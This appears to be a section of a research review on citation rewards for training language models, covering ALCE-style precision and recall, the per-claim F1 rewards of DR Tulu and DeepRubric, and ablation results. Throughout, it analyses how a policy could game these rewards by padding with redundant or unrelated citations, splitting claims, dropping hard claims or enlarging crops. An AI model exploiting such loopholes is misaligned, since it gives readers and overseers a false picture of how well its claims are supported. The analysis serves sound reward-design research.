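Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, made the opposite complaint, that ALCE's precision score penalizes surplus citations too harshly. They argue that if two cited references contain the same information, the score may count both as irrelevant although both contribute. This happens when the shared information supports only part of the sentence. In the earlier example, where two sources support the first half of a sentence and one supports the second half, ALCE's score counts both duplicates as irrelevant. If each reference supports the whole sentence alone, both pass.

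Their alternative counts a citation as relevant if it supports the sentence alone, or if it does so when combined with some subset of the other citations that doesn't support the sentence by itself. Each duplicate passes this test, because the source for the second half doesn't support the whole sentence alone but does when combined with either duplicate. An unrelated source still fails, because adding it to an insufficient set doesn't make the set sufficient, and the definition excludes sets that are already sufficient.

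That exclusion appears in the text but not in the printed formula, which requires only that the citation and some subset of the other citations together support the sentence. If a sentence cites one source that fully supports it and another on an unrelated subject, the two together still support it, so the formula counts the unrelated source as relevant. Any other citation on a supported sentence would pass in the same way. A programmer who implemented a reward from the formula instead of the paragraph above it would therefore let the policy add any citation to a supported sentence without penalty.

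The published scores don't settle which version the experiments used. Any citation that passes ALCE's test also passes both versions, so either one should give precision at least as high as ALCE's. Precision was higher on ASQA and ELI5, for all 13 combinations of model and training on each dataset. But on WebGLM-QA, a third set of questions, it was 4 to 8 points lower than ALCE's for all six fine-tuned models, which neither version can produce. One possible explanation is that the program never joined a citation with all of the others at once, in which case two sources that each support half of a sentence would both fail.

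The choice of rule greatly changes the scores of some models. On ELI5, GPT-3.5-turbo's ALCE precision was 24.9, the lowest of seven models given only two examples of the task. Under the new rule, its answers scored 47.2, the third highest. A training reward based on one rule would discourage citation habits that are acceptable under the other.

Qian and colleagues also changed recall. They leave an uncited sentence out of the average if all the retrieved passages together fail to support it. They wanted to avoid penalizing transitions and common knowledge, such as the statement that humans can walk but not fly, but the rule also exempts invented facts, which the retrieved passages don't support either. In a training reward, it would remove the pressure to drop claims that are hard to support, since the policy could keep them uncited without lowering its recall. It would also discourage speculative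 citations, because citing a doubtful source would bring such a claim back into the average, most likely with a score of 0. Qian and colleagues used this form of recall to compare models, not to train them, and they reported ALCE's scores alongside it because they thought the better choice depends on the situation.

### Per-claim F1 in deep research agents

The citation reward that Shao and colleagues designed for DR Tulu has a different structure. They extract the claims from an answer and join the text of all the sources a claim cites. A language-model judge then gives each claim two ratings:

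- Recall is 1 if the pooled evidence fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly supports it and 0 if it doesn't. For a claim without a citation, recall is 1 if the judge decides that it needs none and 0 otherwise.
- Precision is 1 if the pooled evidence is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. A claim without a citation gets 1.

The harmonic mean of the two ratings is the claim's F1, and the citation reward is

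0.6 × (average F1 over claims) + 0.4 × (share of distinct cited identifiers that are real).

An identifier is real if it matches a text snippet that the agent actually retrieved. The complete set of cases for a single claim is short:

| Claim | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citation, and it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No citation, and it needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites evidence that does not support it | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
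| Cites evidence that partly supports it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cites evidence that fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites evidence rated as supporting but irrelevant | 0.5 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

Precision changes the score only in the last row, which should almost never occur. Zhu and colleagues, who adapted this reward for DeepRubric, published the instructions they gave their judge. Partial support means that the evidence backs more than half of the claim. Evidence is relevant if it backs some of the claim's key points, and irrelevant if it is almost unrelated. Evidence that backs more than half of a claim can hardly be almost unrelated to it, so a judge that follows both instructions should not rate the same evidence as both partial support and irrelevant. In effect, this F1 is a recall score that raises partial support from 0.5 to 0.67.

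As a result, a factual claim scores 0 whether it has no citation or an irrelevant one, so the break-even probability is 0, as it was for recall alone. The two-sentence answer above has a citation reward of 0.70, which does not change if the policy removes the wrong citation or adds two sources to the first sentence, whether redundant or unrelated. Adding the unrelated pair would, however, cut ALCE's F1 from 0.50 to 0.33.

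This reward encourages extra citations only when the policy's first source may not support the claim. If the first source reliably supports it, adding a second leaves the reward unchanged, so training neither encourages nor discourages the addition. Otherwise, each further source raises the chance that the pooled evidence supports the claim, as it did under recall alone. Some of those sources would lower precision under ALCE's rule, but none do here. If this reward leads to padding, the padding should therefore appear mostly on the claims that are hardest to support.

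The formula does discourage citations on transitions and summaries, which score 1 without a source and risk a lower score with one. If the judge decides with probability *d* that a sentence needs a citation, leaving it uncited scores 1 − *d* on average. A source that either fully supports the sentence or doesn't support it at all is therefore worth citing only if its chance of support exceeds 1 − *d*. That threshold is 0.1 for a factual claim with *d* = 0.9 and 0.9 for a transition with *d* = 0.1. The formula thus directs citations fairly well to the sentences that need them, though it doesn't limit how many each one gets.

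The same rule gives filler a small advantage. Transitions count as perfect claims, so adding two of them to an answer with one supported and one unsupported claim raises its average F1 from 0.50 to 0.75. This rewards extra sentences rather than extra citations, and a separate reward for content may offset it.

### The 40% for valid identifiers

The second part of the reward discourages invented sources, since citing an identifier that doesn't exist lowers the share. Once every identifier is real, adding more real citations has no effect. But an answer with no citations gets 0 for this part, so its first real citation adds the full 0.4, whether or not the source supports anything. In an answer with 20 factual claims, supporting one claim adds 0.03, so that first citation adds about as much as supporting 13 claims. Shao and colleagues also use a separate format reward, 30% of which depends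 on the answer containing at least one citation. Both incentives end after the first citation, so they encourage a policy that never cites to start citing but don't encourage one that already cites to add more.

Answers that contain invented identifiers are an exception. If three of an answer's four identifiers are real, the share of real identifiers is 0.75. Citing four more real snippets raises that share to 0.875, which adds 0.05 to the citation reward even though the invented identifier remains. ALCE's average precision allows the same kind of dilution, but here the added sources only have to exist.

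Zhu and colleagues kept the per-claim F1 and the 0.6 and 0.4 weights but replaced the share of real identifiers with

*Q* × (0.7 + 0.1*d* + 0.2*n*).

*Q* is the share of identifiers that are real, multiplied by the share of cited passages in the answer that are long enough to be meaningful (at least four words or similar units, and at least 18 characters). The term *d* (here not a probability) measures how widely and evenly the citations are spread through the answer. The term *n* is the number of distinct real sources divided by six, up to a maximum of 1. The formula therefore directly rewards citing more real sources, up to six, whether or not they support anything.

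The bonus for citing more sources is small. With *Q* = 1 and the spread unchanged, going from one distinct source to six adds 0.067 to the citation reward. In an answer with 30 claims, that equals the reward for supporting about three more of them. The citation reward makes up a fifth of the total, so the total rises by 0.013, about as much as it would if one of ten equally weighted content criteria went up by one grade on the five-grade scale. Six sources is not many for a research report, and a seventh adds nothing to the reward. Still, a policy with only three good sources can add 0.04 to its citation reward, half of the possible bonus, by attaching three unrelated snippets to claims that already have full support. The per-claim F1 won't fall, because it scores each claim's evidence as a whole.

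The way Zhu and colleagues divide an answer into claims creates a larger loophole. Each citation is a pair of tags around the text it supports, each tagged passage counts as one claim, and the policy decides where the tags go. Suppose 20 of an answer's 30 claims have full support and the other 10 have none, for an average F1 of 0.67. If the policy splits ten of the supported passages in two and cites the same source for both halves, 30 of 40 claims are supported and the average rises to 0.75. This adds 0.05 to the citation reward, nearly as much as the whole bonus for six sources, without any new evidence or statements. It works only if the judge finds that the source supports each half, and the minimum length in *Q* discourages very small fragments. A count of citations per answer would rise by ten, but a count of distinct sources would stay the same.

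Training affects whether a policy finds any of these openings, and how hard and how long it searches for them. Huang and colleagues restrained their model with a KL penalty whose coefficient was 0.3. Shao and colleagues used 0.001, and Zhu and colleagues used no KL penalty. In the latter two cases, almost nothing in the reward keeps the policy close to its initial citation habits. The restraints on padding are mostly indirect: a maximum answer length, the content criteria, and a first stage of training on another model's cited answers.

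### Reasons to pool the evidence

Pooling makes sense, at least for recall, because many claims need several sources. A sentence that compares two drugs may rely on one trial of each, and a judge who saw the trials separately would find that neither supports the comparison. ALCE pools the sources for recall for this reason.

Precision can be measured without pooling the sources, so the more likely reason for pooling them there is that it takes fewer calls to the judge. A pooled reward takes two calls for each cited claim. ALCE's rule can take seven for a claim with three citations: one for all the sources together, one for each source alone, and one for each pair left when a source is removed. Shao and colleagues scored 256 answers at every training step, eight for each of 32 questions. If each answer had 20 claims with three citations each, pooling would need about 10,000 calls per step,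 and ALCE's rule up to 36,000. Even with pooling, they switched the citation reward off after 650 steps, partly because its many calls greatly slowed training.

A compromise would pool the sources when measuring recall but rate each source's relevance separately. This takes four calls for a claim with three citations, and it restores the penalty for irrelevant sources. If one source fully supports the claim and the other two are irrelevant, precision is 1/3 and the claim's F1 falls from 1 to 0.5. Redundant sources would still go unpenalized, since each is relevant when judged alone.

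The extra calls matter less if a small, cheap model can make the judgments. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ask how capable and unbiased a judge must be for its citation ratings to serve as a training reward.

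## Experiments that vary the recall, precision and correctness rewards

A verifier that needs little compute would make any of these rewards practical, but the formulas only show which outputs earn a high reward. To find out what a policy learns from a reward, researchers can train the same model several times and change one part of the reward each time. Few have done this with citation rewards, and those who did reported citation scores but not the number of citations.

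### Removing the citation rewards or the correctness reward

Huang and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2024 with LLaMA-2-7B. The model initially cited sources for very few of its sentences, so they first trained it to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers. They then applied rejection sampling to ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5 separately, using the signed reward with all three weights at 0.2. They repeated this with only the correctness reward, and again with only the two citation rewards.

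| Question set | Rewards | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | before reward training | 34.84 | 69.30 | 62.20 | not reported |
| | all three | 40.24 | 77.65 | 74.96 | 51.3 |
| | correctness only | 41.29 | 49.51 | 67.54 | 56.3 |
| | citation only | 39.79 | 79.42 | 75.69 | 55.9 |
| QAMPARI | before reward training | 17.66 | 16.14 | 17.93 | not reported |
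| | all three | 17.48 | 20.62 | 21.65 | 11.2 |
| | correctness only | 23.12 | 15.99 | 16.73 | 15.3 |
| | citation only | 12.62 | 20.31 | 21.45 | 10.9 |
| ELI5 | before reward training | 12.77 | 49.37 | 43.73 | not reported |
| | all three | 11.87 | 61.27 | 56.45 | 83.0 |
| | correctness only | 13.60 | 41.06 | 43.38 | 88.4 |
| | citation only | 11.17 | 62.92 | 58.51 | 84.3 |

Correctness here is the percentage of the listed key facts that the answers contain. On QAMPARI, five correct items earn full marks.

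On ASQA, training on correctness alone lowered citation recall by 20 points and raised citation precision by 5 points. The model probably left more sentences uncited, since choosing worse sources should have lowered precision too. How often a model cites seems to depend on whether it is rewarded for citing.

QAMPARI provides the clearest evidence on whether the model drops claims, because each item in a list is a separate claim. Adding the citation rewards to the correctness reward shortened the lists by about a quarter and lowered correctness from 23.12 to 17.48. The share of listed items that were correct rose only from 18.1% to 20.7%. The shorter lists contained fewer errors but also left out many correct answers.

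When Huang and colleagues then removed the correctness reward, correctness fell to 12.62. The lists were hardly any shorter, only 17.6% of their items were correct, and the citation scores did not improve. Correctness fell partly because the model dropped claims, but also because it listed more wrong items in place of right ones. On ASQA and ELI5, the same change raised citation recall by less than 2 points and lowered correctness by less than 1, which could be chance.

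These experiments can't separate the effects of the recall and precision rewards, because Huang and colleagues always removed both together. Shao and colleagues also tested the citation reward only as a whole, by turning it on or off. Huang and colleagues say they chose weights of 0.2 empirically, but publish no results for other weights. They also suspect that too little weight on correctness is one reason their final model's answers contained fewer of the expected facts than ChatGPT's on a fourth set of questions, ExpertQA.

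### Shorter answers on ExpertQA

ExpertQA consists of questions that require specialist knowledge. Huang and colleagues used 2,169 of them for testing only. The counts in the last two columns below are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying the team's published figures.

| Training | Sentences | Share supported | Supported sentences | Unsupported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
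| Imitation of ChatGPT only | 7,293 | 51.33% | 3,740 | 3,550 |
| + reinforcement learning | 7,322 | 56.15% | 4,110 | 3,210 |
| + rejection sampling | 7,450 | 63.49% | 4,730 | 2,720 |
| + both | 6,256 | 66.12% | 4,140 | 2,120 |
| + both, with one total reward per answer | 8,012 | 59.42% | 4,760 | 3,250 |

The final model wrote 14% fewer sentences than the imitation model, and a larger share of them had support, which is consistent with claim dropping. But rejection sampling alone achieved most of the improvement in support while slightly increasing the number of sentences, so better citation didn't require shorter answers. The answers became shorter only when reinforcement learning followed rejection sampling. That step removed about 1,200 sentences, roughly half of which had support.

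The share of the model's claims that were factual hardly changed, from 83.46% for the imitation model to 83.78% for the final one. It should have risen more if training had mainly removed false statements, so the missing sentences were probably about as accurate as the ones that remained. But the answers contained almost the same share of the experts' statements, 15.28% before and 15.23% after. That measure uses only three statements per question, so it would not detect the loss of a useful point that the expert hadn't made.

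The answers may also be shorter because the final model replied more often that it didn't know, which the ExpertQA prompt allowed, or because it fitted the same content into fewer, longer sentences. The last row of the table is evidence against the formula alone being the cause. The model in that row trained on the same three rewards, summed and applied once at the end of each answer, and it wrote more sentences than the imitation model. The final model may still have dropped claims, but the measurable loss of content is very small.

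### Irrelevant and redundant citations

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained one model on all three question sets, with a precision reward in place. Citation precision rose from 68.0 to 76.3 on ASQA and from 45.7 to 60.2 on ELI5. Padding with marginal citations should lower precision, so training did not fill the answers with citations that fail the precision check.

Redundant citations that support the sentence are harder to rule out, because they increase the signed reward and count as precise. Huang and colleagues don't report citations per sentence. In one of their sample answers, the final model cites two passages for the statement that Diana Ross recorded "I'm Coming Out", and each passage supports it on its own. The model may have learned to cite this way from ChatGPT, whose prompt contained example answers with two or three citations on a sentence.

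They also inspected 30 of the final model's answers by hand. The percentages they give imply 19 citation errors: 12 misread passages, 6 irrelevant citations (31.58%), which they call "redundant", and one mix-up of passage numbers. The irrelevant citations typically occur when no retrieved passage is useful and the model answers from memory but cites something anyway. For example, when asked what spin is in quantum mechanics, the model wrote that particles can be in a spin-up or spin-down state and cited two passages that mention neither state.

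A break-even probability of 1/4 would encourage such guesses. But the prompt also told the model to cite at least one document in every sentence, which could produce the same behavior without any reward. Huang and colleagues did not publish a comparable inspection of the imitation model, so we can't tell whether reward training made this error more or less common.

### F1 against a reference answer

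*GenProve* (Wei, Wang et al., 2026) tested a reward based on a fixed list of correct citations. The model, Qwen3-8B, attaches links to each sentence it writes. A link names a document, a sentence in it, and whether the answer quotes, condenses or infers from that sentence. Each training question has a reference answer with about eight links on average. For every reference sentence, the reward program finds the most similar sentence in the model's answer and computes the F1 between the two sentences' links, or gives 0 if no sentence is similar enough. The provenance reward is the average of these scores over the reference sentences. A second reward measures how closely the answer's wording matches the reference, averaged over the sentences the model wrote.

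They trained with GRPO on both rewards together and on each one alone. BLEU and METEOR in the table both compare the answer's words with the reference's, but BLEU penalizes extra words more, while METEOR mostly penalizes missing ones. The quality score comes from a language-model judge and runs from 0 to 5.

| Reward | Link precision | Link recall | Link F1 | BLEU | METEOR | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
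| None (before GRPO) | 53.22 | 51.65 | 50.48 | 41.82 | 59.96 | 2.62 |
| Both | 54.96 | 51.26 | 51.21 | 42.22 | 59.39 | 3.14 |
| Link F1 only | 67.27 | 58.60 | 60.32 | 24.60 | 54.97 | 2.71 |
| Wording only | 27.10 | 24.08 | 24.67 | 11.94 | 25.06 | 2.20 |

Training on link F1 alone raised precision by 14 points and recall by 7. With a fixed list of reference links, recall divided by precision equals the number of links the model gives for each reference link. The ratio of the published averages, a rough estimate of that number, fell from 0.97 to 0.87. At an F1 of about 0.5, any link with more than a 25% chance of being correct is worth adding. The model still seems to have become more selective, and its score evidently gained more from better selection than from guessing.

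This estimate covers only the sentences that the program matched to the reference. Extra sentences and their links don't lower the F1 reward, and they increase the chance that one sentence closely matches the reference. When the model trained on F1 alone, BLEU fell by 17 points while METEOR fell by only 5, which is what longer answers would produce. The wording reward has the opposite weakness. It is an average over the model's own sentences, so a single safe sentence can earn the maximum reward. Training on it alone cut METEOR from 60 to 25, as very short answers would.

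Wei and colleagues don't report answer lengths or the number of links after training, so both explanations are inferences from the formulas. They conclude that the two rewards complement each other. Training on both rewards gave the best quality score, although link F1 rose by less than a point.

### Rewarding and penalizing each citation

In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (Pandya, 2026), the reward added 5 points for a correct citation, subtracted 5 for a wrong one and subtracted 10 for a citation number that matched none of the passages provided. Other parts of the reward covered factual consistency, fluency and length. Taken alone, the 5-point bonus and penalty mean that adding a citation raises the expected reward when the citation is more likely to be right than wrong. Pandya trained six models with 250 million to 7 billion parameters to hold conversations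 in English and Hindi, first by imitation and then with 500 steps of GRPO.

The GRPO stage changed no model's citation F1 by more than 0.004. Five of the six models already scored 0.98 in English, so the four answers sampled for each prompt probably cited similarly, which left GRPO little to learn from. Pandya also mentions the KL penalty, a mostly all-or-nothing citation score, and the small number of sampled answers (2,000) as possible reasons. The result is weak evidence that such a reward is harmless, because the reward had little effect of any kind. Pandya measured whether a response contained a citation but didn't report how many it contained.

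The sixth model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, stopped citing in English during the imitation stage, before the reward was in use, and the 5-point bonus did not bring the citations back. If none of the sampled answers contains a citation, none earns the bonus, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Likewise, a policy can't learn to pad answers with surplus citations unless it sometimes does so already.

Pandya also removed cited passages from the prompts to see whether the citations would disappear. For Mistral-7B, the largest model, 77% of them disappeared before any training. After the imitation stage, none did, even though the model's citation F1 was 0.77. On the examples tested, the model had learned to write a citation whether or not the passage was there. But for the smaller Flan-T5 models, between 81% and 91% of the citations disappeared.

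### Recall without precision

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on citation recall alone and counted its citations. In the nearest equivalent, *MCite-RL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images of document pages and to cite its evidence by drawing a box on the page. The model first crops the page, in one or more steps, to the part it needs. One reward, a form of recall, is the share of the correct region that the last crop covers, so a crop of the whole page earns the full reward. A second reward is the area shared by the final box and the correct region, divided by the total area the two cover. This score falls if the box misses evidence or includes too much, and for any single box it rises and falls with F1.

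They removed parts of the reward from a 7-billion-parameter model, with these results on questions about Wikipedia pages:

| Rewards | Overlap of final box (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36.05 | 60.00 |
| Without the coverage reward | 34.50 | 57.60 |
| Without the overlap reward | 13.15 | 54.00 |
| Without either citation reward | 20.56 | 54.20 |
| Without the answer reward | 41.65 | 53.20 |

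With coverage as the only citation reward, the boxes were worse than with no citation reward. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model made its crops too large to satisfy the coverage reward. A box that contains all the evidence but has an overlap of 13% is nearly eight times as large as the evidence. This is over-citing by area instead of by number of sources, and a reward that penalized surplus area prevented it. The comparison with text is loose because the model draws only one box per answer, the coverage reward applies to the crop made before that box, and enlarging a crop is easier than finding and attaching another source.

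Removing the answer reward raised the overlap score but lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues found the same trade-off on ASQA and ELI5, but it was much smaller.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that writes critiques of other models' answers. Its first reward measured how many of the points in human critiques the model had also made. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. Switching to F1 worked for a while, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques and its responses became far too long. A repeated critique should lower precision, so the judge was presumably counting each repetition as another match. The researchers told the judge to check for repetition first. The paper reports no figures for either failure.

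Selecting among finished answers has a similar but milder effect. *SelfCite* (2025), a paper on citing individual sentences from a long text, includes a comparison that always kept the sampled answer with the longest citations. Recall improved, precision fell from 77.9 to 73.6, and the average length of the cited text grew from 83.5 to 139.8 tokens. The comparison did not train the model, but it shows that citing more text can raise recall while lowering precision, which a recall-only reward would encourage.

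### Precision rewards for long factual answers

There seems to be no experiment that isolates citation precision either. The closest is the work of Chen and colleagues on factual precision, the share of claims that a web search confirms. Because this reward resembles average citation recall, their results are evidence about claim dropping and not about surplus citations. They warn that it makes answers less detailed, but their published comparison of rewards gives a different picture. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with several combinations of their three rewards and averaged the results over six sets of questions:

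| Reward | Factual precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, ten times the weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

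With precision as the only reward, the total number of claims per answer fell from about 46 to 40, but the number of supported claims rose by more than a quarter. One reason may be that the precision formula adds 1 to the denominator. An answer with a single, supported claim scores only 0.5, while one with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.73, so a very short answer is no longer the best choice.

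Answers did lose detail earlier, in the supervised stage. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest factual precision. Supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. Selecting for precision may not be the only cause, because this stage also taught the model to reason at length before answering. When they tried training on pairs of better and worse answers, they paired only answers of similar length, because the more factual answer tended to be shorter.

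When precision was the only reward, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, and Chen and colleagues found that some of the facts had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for detail produced more supported facts, but the judge preferred the answers even less often. The relevance reward, which is given only if a judge prefers the new answer, brought the preference rate back above 50% with almost no loss of supported facts. It serves a similar purpose to a correctness reward but doesn't require a list of expected facts.

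*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also includes a penalty for excessive length or redundancy in its reward. It prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training.

The comparison with citation rewards holds only for the choice of whether to include a claim that may fail the check. Chen and colleagues' verifier finds its own evidence, so their model couldn't get a doubtful claim to pass by attaching another source. A model that cites sources can do this, and it can also read them before choosing what to write, which should help it predict which claims will pass. Citation rewards also give it an incentive to omit true claims that a web search would confirm but its own sources don't cover.

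### F1@K and a target number of facts

F1@K, a measure for long factual answers, counters claim dropping by setting a target of *K* supported facts. Precision is the share of claims that have support, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1. If *S* of an answer's *T* claims have support and *S* is below the target, the harmonic mean is

F1@K = 2*S* / (*T* + *K*).

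This is the formula for F1 against a fixed list, with *K* in place of the list's length, so the threshold for adding a claim is again half the current score. If the target is 20 and eight of an answer's ten claims are supported, the score is 0.53, and adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above 27%. Under average citation recall, that chance would have to be above 80%. Once 20 of the answer's 25 claims are supported, recall can't rise, and the threshold is about 80%.

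A citation reward could use the same formula by counting only claims that their cited sources support. The policy would then have an incentive to keep a difficult claim in a short answer. It would also gain from adding speculative claims and easy filler until it reached the target. The formula does not penalize extra citations on a claim that already has support.

The result also depends on how the designer chooses *K*. VeriScore, the program Chen and colleagues use to check claims, sets *K* to the median number of claims in answers to a whole set of questions. Chen and colleagues call this number semi-arbitrary and report the number of supported claims instead. Training with this *K* would reward filler on a question that needs three facts and stop rewarding additional detail too early on one that needs fifty.

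## Deep research agents trained with a citation reward

Most of the experiments above used short answers or rewards that depended heavily on citations. A deep research agent writes a report of a thousand words or more, and its citation reward is one of several. Shao and colleagues, for DR Tulu-8B, and Zhu and colleagues, for DeepRubric-8B, have described such training in detail. Citation precision and recall rose for both models, but neither team published the number of citations before and after reward training, the comparison most needed to test for padding.

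### Criteria that change during training

DR Tulu-8B started as Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 16,000 example research sessions, most of which GPT-5 wrote. They then trained it with GRPO on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers.

The main reward in this second stage is a score against a list of criteria for each question. For a little over half of the questions, a program searched for relevant documents before training, and a language model turned them into starting criteria. The other questions came from a dataset that already had criteria. These starting criteria stay in place for the whole run, while others come and go:

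1. The policy writes eight answers to the question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, their search results and the current criteria, and proposes new criteria. A positive one describes a strength or a finding that the list doesn't yet cover, and a negative one describes a fault.
3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The reward is the weighted sum of these marks divided by the total weight of the positive criteria.
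4. The program deletes any added criterion on which all eight answers got the same mark. Of the rest, it keeps at most the five whose marks vary most.

Shao and colleagues tested this on a single request for a survey of research on retrieval-augmented generation (answering with the help of a search system). Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code, which the one starting criterion didn't cover. The code became rarer after new negative criteria penalized it. The team also meant the mechanism to suppress copying from sources, although *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that common defenses only move that problem elsewhere.

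Criteria that change could also suppress padding, but like GRPO itself, they have an effect only if the eight answers contain different amounts of padding.

### Citation scores before and after

Shao and colleagues measured citation quality on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark with 100 test questions about scientific literature. The benchmark's citation precision depends on whether the cited sources support a statement, and its citation recall excludes statements that need no citation. Between the end of the imitation stage and the end of reinforcement learning, precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and recall from 51.6 to 71.6.

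Gemini 2.5 Flash judged this evaluation, and a different model gave the training rewards, so the gain isn't just an adaptation to the training judge. Such adaptation was a real possibility, because when Shao and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the model received a higher training reward but did far worse on the benchmarks. They list reward hacking as one possible reason.

They applied the citation reward for the first 650 steps, by which point the score had stopped improving. They applied it again from step 3,350 to the end at step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. Zhu and colleagues list scores for two checkpoints in between. In the table, content coverage is the benchmark's score for how well an answer meets its list of content criteria.

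| DR Tulu-8B checkpoint | Citation reward | Citation precision | Citation recall | Content coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of imitation stage | not yet in use | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 |
| Step 1,000 | off since step 650 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| Step 1,900 | off | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.6 |
| Step 4,000 | on again since step 3,350 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 |

All of the improvement in citation scores came in the first 1,000 steps. After that, recall fell by 4.5 points while content coverage rose by 7.6. The model probably kept adding claims to meet the content criteria and didn't find support for all of them. This is the opposite of claim dropping, where a model leaves out important content to protect its citation score. Changes of a few points between single checkpoints could be noise, but the rise in coverage from 81.4 to 92.4 is hard to reconcile with claim dropping.

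The evidence on padding is less clear. Precision of about 90 means that few statements in the answers can have only irrelevant sources. But as with ALCE's precision, redundant citations don't lower the score if they support the statement.

### Two runs from the same checkpoint

The gains after the imitation stage came from several rewards acting together. To isolate the effect of the citation reward, Shao and colleagues trained two copies of the model from step 650 to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without, keeping all other settings the same. Averaged over four benchmarks of long answers, the copy trained with the reward scored 60.6 and the copy trained without it scored 61.2.

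A gap of 0.6 is too small to show that either run was better. Changing only the tool that the finished model used to read web pages moved its average by 0.5. Search results also vary. When the team sent the same query to Google twice in quick succession, the two lists of ten results shared fewer than eight on average. Each condition also had only one training run.

The test does suggest that removing the reward caused no large loss of citation quality in those 650 steps. The two runs scored 86.4 and 86.7 on ScholarQA-CS2, where the overall score is the unweighted average of two content scores and two citation scores. If citation precision and recall had each dropped by 10 points without the reward, both content scores, which were about 85 and 95 in the main run at step 1,000, would have had to rise to about 100 to keep the overall scores this close. The reward may matter more over a longer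 period, since citation performance did drop at some point before step 3,350, but Shao and colleagues don't say by how much.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the criteria, not the citation reward, were the main source of the gains in overall quality. Their test can't show whether the citation reward led the model to cite too much. Both runs began with a model that had already trained on that reward for 650 steps, so both inherited any citation habits it had learned, and removing the reward would do little to reverse them. They also compared only benchmark scores, which wouldn't reveal even a large difference in the number of citations. A proper test would compare citations per claim in two runs, one with the citation reward and one without it from the first step of reinforcement learning.

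They do publish one count, an average of 35.8 citations per answer for the reward-trained model on ScholarQA-CS2. Answers averaged 1,889 tokens, so the model gave about one citation per 53 tokens. The 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper give the same count, although the final model changed from step 1,900 to step 4,000. The count therefore probably describes the earlier checkpoint. They give no matching figure for the imitation model. Since both models are public, another team could run them on the same questions and count citations per claim without training anything. This wouldn't isolate the effect of the citation reward, but it would show whether citations became denser during reinforcement learning.

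### A sample answer on a gene variant

One published answer shows what surplus citations from DR Tulu can look like. The question is about CACNA1A, a gene for part of a calcium channel in nerve cells. Variants of this gene can cause migraine with temporary paralysis on one side of the body, or ataxia, a loss of coordination. The model had to decide how one variant causes disease, for instance by disabling the channel or making it overactive.

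The answer contains 39 citations to 14 search snippets, and four of those snippets account for 21 of the citations. A long report may need the same source in several places, but this answer repeats the same few points across sections and attaches the same sources each time. It cites one snippet, from a PubMed entry titled "Familial hemiplegic migraine", six times for the point that only certain mutations cause both this migraine and ataxia. In two of those places, the model adds a further inference, once about gene dosage and once about effects in several domains.

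Near the end, the answer recommends four kinds of experiment that could settle the question, and each recommendation has a citation:

| Suggested experiment | Title or type of the cited source |
|---|---|
| Measure calcium currents in cells with the variant | a list of 90 variants reported for a form of ataxia |
| Measure the activity of nerve cells | a source on CACNA1A mutations in migraine |
| Grow nerve cells from human stem cells | an entry in a gene database |
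| Test how the variant interacts with a disabled copy of the gene | the PubMed entry on migraine |

A suggestion for future work is the model's own reasoning and needs no source. For the first experiment, the model adds that variant catalogs emphasize the need for functional studies, but a list of variants seems unlikely to include such a statement. DR Tulu's instructions tell the model to cite only factual claims and to avoid citing filler.

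The model also formats its citations oddly. The instructions tell it to put citation tags around the claim, but it usually writes the claim without tags and then adds a short restatement of the source inside the tags. A faithful restatement is very likely to pass a check against its own source, so under a per-claim reward the model can safely add one almost anywhere. If the scoring program counts each tagged passage as a claim, as the one by Zhu and colleagues does, adding five restatements that each score 1.0 would raise the average F1 of a 20-claim answer from 0.70 to 0.76, whether or not they help the reader.

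However, the citation reward probably didn't create this habit. Shao and colleagues show a GPT-5 answer from their imitation data that has the same form, a claim followed by a restated snippet. DR Tulu most likely learned the habit from that data, before it received any reward. Reinforcement learning may have preserved or strengthened it, but one answer from the finished model isn't enough to tell which, and there is no answer by the imitation model to the same question to compare it with.

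The example is weak evidence for other reasons too. Shao and colleagues chose it to illustrate an answer that relates several sources to one another, so it may contain more citations than usual. The questions in this test also describe the kinds of evidence the answer should contain, which encourages heavy citing. The published version lists only the titles of the sources, without the text of the snippets, so a reader can't check whether the list of variants includes a remark about functional studies after all.

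### DeepRubric-8B

Zhu and colleagues started with the same Qwen3-8B model but fixed their criteria before training. A language model split each topic into increasingly narrow sub-questions, and a search program found documents for each. A model then turned some of the narrowest sub-questions into criteria, about seven per task, and wrote a research question to match them. The citation reward made up 0.2 of the total reward.

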